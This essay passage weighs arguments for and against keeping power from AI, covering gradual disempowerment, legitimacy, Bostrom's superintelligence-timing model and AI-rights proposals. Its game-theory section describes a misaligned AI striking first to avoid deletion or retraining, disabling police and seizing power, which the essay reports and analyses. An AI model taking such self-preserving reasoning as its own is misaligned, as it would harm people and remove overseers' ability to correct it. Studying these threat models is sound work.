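### People could resist

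A slow process gives people time to notice it. Davidson thinks this is a reason to leave much of the work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that new technology tends to provoke. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each change how AI spreads, which would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

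This criticism is fair, but the examples also show the limits of resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. The Hollywood writers won restrictions on AI, but they had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will remove this kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still need people, which is a reason against Davidson's advice to wait.

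Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI owning assets, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. Mowshowitz doubts that compulsory oversight would achieve much, since the overseers would know that they couldn't judge the AI's decisions and might lose their jobs if they slowed it down. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that society may already be too bad at recognising such problems to correct them. If so, Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic about today's institutions.

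### Nobody has identified a point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, but they leave it to future research to find the tipping points. This gap matters because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, the wholesaler has not permanently lost control, because it could rebuild its departments at great expense, or go bankrupt and leave its customers to a firm that people can still run. The position would be much worse if no such firm existed.

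Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return is partly a matter of degree and could come years before any physical threat to human survival, and allows that it may already have passed with the early 2025 release of r1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. A threshold that might be decades away or already past is of little use to a government.

But not knowing where the threshold lies is also a reason to be careful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may not notice small losses of human control until they have ceded authority, and calls for ways to measure such losses over time. An organisation can at least measure how hard it would be to go back. The wholesaler could switch off its purchasing AI for one week each year and record the cost. If the cost rose from £50,000 in the second year to £5 million in the sixth, the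 board would know that its right to dismiss the system was losing value, even if nobody could say exactly when it would become worthless.

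## The view that humans should keep power even at a price

Some people think humans should refuse to put AI in charge even where it would do the job better. If an AI could run a country's health service well enough to save 5,000 people a year who would die under human ministers, anyone who favours keeping the ministers would need a good reason. The usual reasons are that government by AI would be illegitimate, that humans should direct their own history, and that nobody knows how to make such an AI safe.

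### Legitimacy

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. In a post on X on 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit printed in full, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this but would object to autocracy even if it were true, and he wrote that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

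People also oppose autocracy for practical reasons. Dictators tend to enrich themselves, hide their mistakes and hand power to incompetent heirs, and a well-designed AI might do none of this. Amodei grants that the autocrat may govern well, so the argument doesn't depend on those reasons. It depends only on the idea that people are entitled to govern themselves, even if they do it badly.

It is less clear what the argument rules out. Democracies already give a lot of power to unelected judges and central bankers. Most citizens accept this because an elected parliament created those offices and can change them. If parliament let an AI set interest rates on the same terms, the comparison with autocracy would be weak. It would be much stronger if parliament could not take the power back, because people born later would live under a ruler they had not chosen and could not remove.

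In his post, Amodei suggests that AI's proper political role is to help voters. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discussed using AI to collect citizens' opinions and help them find compromises, and he says it clearly implied that humans would keep making the political decisions. He also opposes AI companies seizing power, even if they then give it to an AI.

### Human primacy

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, defends human control on different grounds. Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, and OpenAI published a version of it as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's own. The title refers to the belief that humans will stop running the world, which Ball thinks most of the AI industry holds but rarely states. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent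 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, though they don't necessarily think it is good.

The essay describes how market competition could bring this about, much as in Critch and Russell's "production web". Once human managers only slow a company's AI down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and markets may end up serving machines at least as much as people. Ball accepts that humans might benefit greatly if the machines valued them highly, but still rejects this outcome.

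According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball argues that humans should stay in control because they built society and civilisation. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

The argument from history is weaker than it sounds. Building something often gives people a claim to it, but nobody alive today built most of civilisation, so they would have to inherit that claim. Someone could reply that AI systems are heirs too, because they learned from human writing. Ball could answer that people don't need to earn the right to run their own society, just as a family doesn't need to justify making its own decisions when a wiser stranger offers to make them. That argument seems better to me, but it no longer depends on who built civilisation.

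Ball also attacks the sense of inevitability. He told the Harvard audience that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, but humans could still lose control slowly. Ball conceded that he might be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, many of the basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. The Salient, in an article hostile to the lecture, understood this to include restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry.

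### Safety

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, bases his case for human control on the danger of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most dangerous systems would combine high autonomy, wide generality and intelligence at or above the human level. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be a useful tool. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a person decides what to do with its results. Aguirre thinks people cannot reliably control a system that has all three and is much smarter and faster than they are, so he wants governments to stop companies from building one.

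The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a politically broad coalition published in 2026, also calls for humans to stay in charge. It calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

These proposals go further than withholding positions of power from AI. A company could promise never to put its AI in charge of anything and still build the system that Aguirre fears. Bales and Carlsmith both point out that a capable enough system might take power that no one offered it. People who worry mainly about safety therefore tend to favor limits on what AI can do, while people who worry about legitimacy can accept very capable AI as long as it doesn't rule.

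### If people knew that the AI was benevolent

If everyone knew that the health-service AI was benevolent and would remain so, the safety argument would mostly disappear. The AI could still make honest mistakes, but human ministers make those too. The Declaration would still require public support before anyone built a superintelligence, but that requirement is about legitimacy rather than safety.

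Amodei's argument would still hold if an AI governed well, because it already assumes a ruler who does. But it might not hold if voters approved the arrangement. If 70% chose in a referendum to give the AI control of the health service, and could take it back at the next election, the arrangement would be hard to call illegitimate. Ball's argument would still imply that the voters were making a mistake, provided the AI really was directing the country, because good government by a machine is not government by humans.

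Nobody is close to having this kind of knowledge about an advanced AI, so the safety argument is the most urgent of the three. It is also the one that progress in AI research could remove, which means a person who relies on it alone is arguing for a delay in giving AI power.

### The dispute of November 2026

Ball's lecture did not single out any company, but a few weeks later executives at the leading ones were arguing about the same issue in public.

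Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, a Romanian report from Antena 3, dates the remark to 16 November and adds that Altman compared such a life to that of a pampered Labrador. At the DealBook Summit the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He acknowledged there that avoiding one would be difficult. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said companies would have to deal with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

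On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was reflecting on the approach of superintelligence after Anthropic's AI made a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem.

Three days later Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees had come to agree that people would hand over authority safely, and in many cases should. As Mills describes their reasoning, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, if AI becomes better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to let it take over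 those decisions would be irrational, or even unethical.

Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, attributes the slide to the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and quotes more of it. The phrase appeared in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years, so it could have been a joke and is weak evidence of a plan.

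Amodei wrote in reply the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He then accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", Axios reported (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios told Castro that it stood by its story.

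The report and the denial can both be true, because Amodei described his own views and Mills's sources described those of some of Amodei's employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a blog post on the dispute, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements and thought that "top AI executives" in the Axios article mostly meant OpenAI. If so, at least some of the criticism came from a competitor, which does not make it wrong. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also rejected the silent consensus, so not all of the company's staff share the view Mills described.

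Lovely accepted that Amodei wanted democratic control of AI but argued that he was applying the idea too late. A democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build a technology that could replace human labour, and Lovely doubted that any public would vote to build one. Democracies don't normally vote on inventions before companies develop them, but Amodei himself thinks this one could be among the most serious threats to national security in a century.

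Lovely's point about timing is harder to answer. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine a group of democratic governments jointly overseeing the technology, and that setting this up would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If he is right about both, the AI could arrive before the institutions meant to make its use legitimate. He has called for AI development to slow down, but that would help only if governments use the extra time to build those institutions.

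### Performing tasks and governing

Amodei's critics could also quote his earlier remarks. In a February 2026 interview with The New York Times, he said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills notes that Amodei has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to people. The Straits Times pointed out that his November post did not address these statements.

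The post offers a way to reconcile them. Amodei says that people confuse government by AI, which he opposes, with AI that performs whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks can save many lives but can also destroy jobs too quickly, and he does not expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

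This works well for a self-driving car. The passenger chooses the destination, and a country can let software drive cars without letting it govern. A robot surgeon is similar, because the patient can refuse the operation.

Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task is harder to apply in intensive care. Suppose a hospital has 12 free beds and 20 patients who need one. If doctors and the public have agreed that beds go to the patients most likely to survive, an AI that estimates each patient's chances is performing a task. But if the AI also decides whether a young patient with poor chances should come before an old one with good chances, it is deciding whose life matters more. The decision is life-critical, and it also gives the AI power over all 20 patients. The distinction still works if "governing" includes choosing the aims and "performing a task" means pursuing aims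 that people have set, but Amodei did not specify this in his remark about life-critical cases.

Two of his older predictions are harder to reconcile with this view. He predicted that an AI could run a laboratory and give orders to its human staff, which is a position of power even though it does not involve governing a country. He also raised the possibility, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, but deciding what a whole society rewards is a large part of governing it.

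The distinction between tasks and governing also applies to only one decision at a time. Everything the wholesaler in the previous section gave to AI was clearly a task, yet the firm still lost the ability to run itself. Amodei writes that no single decision-maker should make such choices, and that governments, companies and consumers will each make some of them. That is a reasonable way to decide whether people want self-driving cars, but it could also lead a society to hand over its government gradually without anyone having decided to. So the distinction removes much of the tension in Amodei's remarks but gives little protection against a handover that happens task by task.

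Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model, makes a more useful distinction. The version published in January 2026 says that Anthropic expects to let AI act on its own more widely as trust in it grows. But it treats giving AI high-stakes power that people cannot take back as a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which the company wants to avoid for now wherever possible. It also warns that people could take this step by accident, a warning that applies to cases like the wholesaler's.

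The words "for now" matter, though. Amodei writes that people should never trade self-determination for efficiency, while the constitution allows that people might one day give AI irrevocable power. A company that worried only about safety could consistently hold the constitution's position, since it might come to trust its systems, but more trust should make no difference to someone who thinks government by AI is illegitimate in itself.

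### Nobody has shown how humans would stay in control

Mowshowitz thinks the executives' promises are empty because none of them has said how people would control a superintelligence. He argues that most AI companies know the public does not want a handover but have no better plan. They talk about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps the AI, will work out the details. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

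The most detailed reply Mowshowitz discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others, and to keep the trusted ones ahead so that no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. But Barak himself says this will fail on the current path. According to Mowshowitz, it would also require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

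An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" adds that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that handed the most over to machines. Ball describes market pressure in the same way, and this pressure explains why a chief executive's sincere opposition may change very little.

Mowshowitz's objection is strong against companies that promise both superintelligence and human control, but it weakens the case for humans keeping power much less. If people ought to stay in charge, and nobody can stay in charge of a superintelligence, then nobody should build one yet. Aguirre already accepts this. The objection is harder for Altman and Amodei to answer, because their companies are trying to build very powerful AI.

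### Which humans would be in control

"Human control" could also mean control by very few humans. The Harvard Salient argues that Ball's remedies would leave knowledge of AI with a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, and that most people would live under those companies instead of under machines. Ball's defenders could say that people have more experience removing human rulers, but they gained that experience when rulers needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues explain why AI could end that dependence.

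Amodei has similarly warned that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In his CBS interview, Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, so he prefers joint oversight by several democracies.

The legitimacy argument deals best with the problem of a human dictator who uses AI to hold power, because it applies to human and AI autocrats for the same reason. Human primacy alone doesn't rule out a world dictator who is human. An argument only about misaligned AI doesn't either, because the dictator's AI might obey perfectly. The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers this case by opposing concentrated power as well as uncontrolled AI.

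### The duty to save lives

The employees whom Mills described would say that the health service's 5,000 extra deaths a year are reason enough to give the AI control. On their view, a minister who knows that the AI would save those people, and keeps control anyway, is letting them die for a principle they may not share. Lovely, who is critical of the AI companies, partly agrees. He writes that if robot surgeons become better than human ones in every respect, it could become unethical to let a human operate when a robot is available. But he sees a great difference between individuals handing over particular decisions and a few technologists handing over everything, permanently, on everyone's behalf.

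People could often get most of the benefit without giving the office to an AI. Suppose the minister keeps the final say but follows the AI's advice on everything except a few controversial decisions, and that this saves 4,500 of the 5,000 lives. Keeping a human in charge would then mean 500 more deaths a year. That is still a terrible number, but democracies already accept losses of this kind. They let elected politicians set speed limits, for example, although a panel of safety engineers would probably choose lower ones and save more lives.

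This shows that people will accept some losses to govern themselves. Amodei's "never" implies that they should accept any loss, however large, which this doesn't show. Altman's remark about cancer has the same difficulty, because a patient with six months to live might gladly give up human control for a cure. None of the executives has said how many deaths would be too many to justify keeping humans in control.

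## The view that withholding power is too costly or itself dangerous

Some people think that a sufficiently capable AI could cure ageing. If they are right, holding AI back could lead to far more than a few thousand deaths a year, because without a cure nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Other critics argue that confinement gives AI a reason to fight, that it may wrong an AI with interests of its own, or that the humans who would keep power often use it badly.

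### Delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease certainly will eventually. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom mainly for his warnings about human extinction.

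The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

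(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below 97.1%. This startling figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, and each further year cuts it by less. But the model also assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year before the launch and miss their chance of a very long life. In the model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce that risk by only about two points, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

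Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is today's risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best plan is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
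|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Other assumptions change the answers. If people care 3% less about each year than the one before, a 50% risk that research cannot reduce becomes a reason never to launch. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, so he suggests building it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting it into general use. The old, the sick and the poor would usually benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

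One assumption makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The model uses the same 2.5% annual chance of dying for everyone, but most deaths occur in old age, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With 0.8% in the formula, the recommended wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to nearly eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. Even so, the case against a delay of several years is much weaker than it appears from the table.

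The model also counts only people who are already alive. Haggstrom objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, and adds that the model leaves out most of what those people want apart from their own well-being. He thinks the average person would think you were mad for asking what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

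Bostrom says that his analysis leaves out future people and doesn't by itself support any policy. Including future people would favour more caution, though not unlimited caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though that risk is far below 97%.

The best reply to the argument from delay is that people can correct a delay more easily than a grant of power. Those who die while humanity waits have lost everything, but the survivors can still change course. If an AI misuses power that people can't take back, there may be nobody left who can correct the mistake. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban, and that enforcing it could require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. These are real dangers, but a later government can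 at least repeal a ban. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his own model, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they don't. This is another reason to keep the choice open, since an irrevocable grant of power gives up the chance to act on later tests.

### Delaying AI and restricting its role

Withholding power from AI could do much less harm than delaying AI. An AI could design a drug and leave a human regulator to decide whether to approve it. Suppose a superintelligence acting freely would bring treatments for ageing to the whole world in 10 years, and one working through human officials would take 12. The restriction would then lead to at most about 124 million more deaths, the number that occur worldwide in two years. This is an enormous number, but stopping AI research for ten years could lead to five times as many.

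Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce anti-ageing treatments without a general system being fully deployed, and says this would be a reason to postpone deploying one considerably. If he is right, using AI in a subordinate role could remove much of the urgency of giving it power. The argument from lost lives is strongest in the life-critical cases Amodei mentioned, where waiting for a person to decide can kill someone.

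But restricting AI's role also protects people less than a delay does, because a superintelligent adviser might still seize power. So both the cost and the benefit are smaller than those of a delay, and we can't work out from Bostrom's numbers which shrinks more. Someone who wants to use those numbers to argue against keeping human ministers or judges would have to show that the cures depend on AI holding those offices.

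### Confinement gives AI a reason to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law's present treatment of AI makes violent conflict more likely. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned system, because a system that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more to it than one that shares 40%. A system that can plan will foresee this and may strike first. It would also expect the police and the government to side with the company, so it would have a reason to disable them too.

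Salib and Goldstein describe a game in which an AI and humans can each attack the other. Humans attack by switching the AI off, changing its goals or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
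| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI does better by attacking whether or not humans attack, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

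Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose this right gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves the humans who exploit it with 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so they avoid a fight, but the AI is still exploited. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Any protection of this kind also leaves humans with less, so the AI has reason to expect that they will withdraw it.

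Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI make contracts, because both sides gain from trade. An AI that wants computing power could sell a vaccine design to get it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring. Courts could enforce a contract of this size but not a general promise not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no independent court to hear the case. For contracts to be worth anything, the AI would also need to be able to own what it earns and sue people who damage it, as corporations already can.

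The figure of 1,667 holds only if both sides value a trade far in the future as much as a trade today. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack is worth. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they write that impatience would in general just mean that more trades were necessary. Their argument works only if the two sides are patient and trade often.

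Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because each side would still do best to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights while AI is still weak, to show by giving something up that humans intend to cooperate.

### What happens when humans have nothing to sell

Such a bargain lasts only while humans have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think human work could stay valuable for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its scarce computer chips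 for something it valued more.

This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most. The AI would then do better to take the energy and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage means only that people could do something useful for the AI, not that the AI could pay them enough to live on or that trading with them would be worth more than taking what they own.

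The problem could also begin well before human work loses its value. In the model, cooperation lasts only if neither side knows when the last trade will come. If an AI expects people to be useless to it in ten years, it has a reason to prepare an attack now, and humans who see this coming have a reason to attack while they still can.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid an AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AI a right to copy itself freely or a broad right to privacy. They think these limits could keep AI in the range where their argument applies, between systems too weak to be a threat and systems so powerful that they have no need to bargain.

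The proposal doesn't fully resolve how hard AI rights should be to override. Salib and Goldstein worry a little that granting them early could be irreversible, but expect people to override them if an AI did something terrible. An AI has less reason to rely on rights that are easy to override, but if overriding them is hard, people may make a dangerous system rich and be unable to undo it. Human property rights pose a milder version of this problem because, although governments can seize property, a wealthy person can't become vastly more capable in a few months.

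The proposal also falls well short of putting AI in charge, since an AI can have a bank account without governing anyone. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, and they point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote in most elections. A country could therefore adopt their whole proposal and still keep every public office for humans. Their argument counts only against stricter confinement, such as Grace's imagined society in which AI systems cannot own or earn anything. It also conflicts with the restrictions on AI ownership that Kulveit and colleagues suggest. That conflict is hard to settle because property might make an AI more peaceful and also give it more influence over people.

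### An AI might have interests of its own

A different argument would apply even to an AI that could never threaten anyone. If an AI's life can go well or badly for it, people have a moral reason to consider its interests, and keeping it subordinate forever, whatever it wants and however responsibly it behaves, could be a serious wrong. People would object to a similar law that barred a group of humans from every position of authority because earlier members had been dangerous.

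Nobody knows whether any AI matters morally. As Salib and Goldstein explain, some philosophers think that conscious experience is enough for a being to matter morally, while others think that it must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. A third view bases welfare on whether a being achieves its goals, which would make it easier for an AI to qualify. Some scientific theories tie consciousness to how information flows through a mind, and others to having a body or a biological brain. Denying protection to AI systems that can suffer could be a moral catastrophe.

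Even if an AI has interests, it may not have a claim to power. Many animals can suffer, which is a good reason not to hurt them, but nobody thinks it entitles them to hold public office. An AI that could understand and take part in public life would have a stronger claim than an animal, but only to fair consideration, and people also have a claim not to live under a ruler they cannot remove.

Training complicates the argument because developers influence what an AI wants. They might produce one that is happy to serve and has no wish to hold office, and keeping it subordinate would then frustrate nothing it cared about. Salib and Goldstein similarly think it may not be wrong to deny privacy to an AI that doesn't value it. This is reasonable up to a point, but most people would be horrified by someone who raised children to enjoy servitude and then cited their contentment as a defence. Conversely,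 a company could train an AI to demand power, and its demands would then be weak evidence of what it was owed.

I think this argument is a good reason to avoid rules people could never change, but a much weaker reason to give AIs positions of power now, while people cannot tell whether an AI has interests or what those interests are.

### Human rulers are flawed too

Many governments start wars, imprison their critics or let preventable diseases spread, and companies have hidden the harm their products do. Even well-meaning officials make serious mistakes. People who want humans to keep power sometimes leave this out and compare a dangerous AI with a wise and accountable human government. If the choice is between an AI and a minister who are both imperfect, it isn't obvious that the minister should always be chosen.

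The economist Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2009 that people should care more about sharing laws with future machines than about sharing values with them. Humans already live alongside millions of strangers with different aims, and they manage it largely because everyone is subject to the same rules about property, contracts and violence. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argued in 2024 for giving AI agents legal freedoms, including the right to own property and make contracts. He thinks AI systems that can get what they want lawfully have less reason to rebel. Both would bring AI into existing institutions instead of trying to keep it permanently under human command.

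Corporations are the closest precedent for governing AI by law. Salib and Goldstein describe them as non-human agents whose goals can conflict with everyone else's. The law lets corporations own property, but it also fines them and requires them to disclose information, and this has worked well enough that few people want to abolish corporations. But human directors run corporations, and the state can imprison those directors. A corporation also can't copy its best employee a million times overnight. The precedent suggests that the law can govern AI, but it doesn't show that this would remain true if AI did most of the work of the economy and the courts.

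Hanson's point about strangers has a similar limit. Laws protect people partly because no single group is strong enough to ignore the law. If AI systems became much more powerful than humans, they might keep obeying the law out of habit or because they needed it to deal with one another. But they could also change it to protect only themselves. People would then be relying on the AI systems' values, which the appeal to law was supposed to avoid.

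The main advantage of human rulers is that people can get rid of bad ones. Voters can dismiss a government and shareholders can replace a chief executive. Even a dictator who cannot lose an election eventually dies. An AI might never grow old, and if it controlled the army and the civil service, people would have no obvious way to remove it.

Someone who agrees with Hanson or Barnett could reply that an AI in office should also be removable. Suppose a city lets an AI run its housing department for two years, keeps enough trained staff to take over, and allows the council to dismiss the AI at any time. If the department had been corrupt or incompetent for decades, refusing to try this would be hard to defend. This reasoning doesn't support a permanent appointment, because the long record of human misrule also shows how much people need to be able to remove whoever governs them.

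## Whether people and institutions withhold authority in practice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI subordinate, while Kulveit and colleagues expect them to give it more and more control. Both predictions are about more capable AI, but people already have to decide how much authority to give today's AI. They tell pollsters they want it to have very little, but in experiments and at work they often give it more.

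### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. For decisions about how to govern the country, 60% wanted AI to have no role and 27% would accept some role. For choosing jurors, 47% wanted no role and 33% would accept some role. Most people did want AI to help forecast the weather and look for fraud in benefit claims. Because "no role" rules out advising as well as ruling, the majority rejected even an AI adviser in government.

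*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a later survey, distinguished more clearly between levels of authority. It asked 3,488 American adults whether AI should do each of eight healthcare tasks alone, with a final human review, or not at all. For translating, 26% would let AI work alone and another 52% wanted a human to review the result. For insurance claims, only 5% would let AI decide alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in the decision. People were more willing to accept AI if a person had to approve everything it did than if it acted alone, and this difference mattered most when the decision could hurt someone.

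These answers might only mean that people think AI makes too many mistakes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly rules out that explanation. It asked 1,397 American adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Some of the 81% may have thought that two readers would catch more errors than one. That is often true, although in chess, adding a human to a computer eventually stopped helping. The poll also asked about a minor position of power, that of a direct supervisor who assigns tasks and schedules. 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program in that role, and 15% were willing.

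The best-known evidence that people want AI to make decisions comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of international online surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

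The 58% is probably a mistake. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37% for nearly the same statement. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes a project report that also gives 37%. In that report, 58% is the share of people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly over three rounds in 2025.

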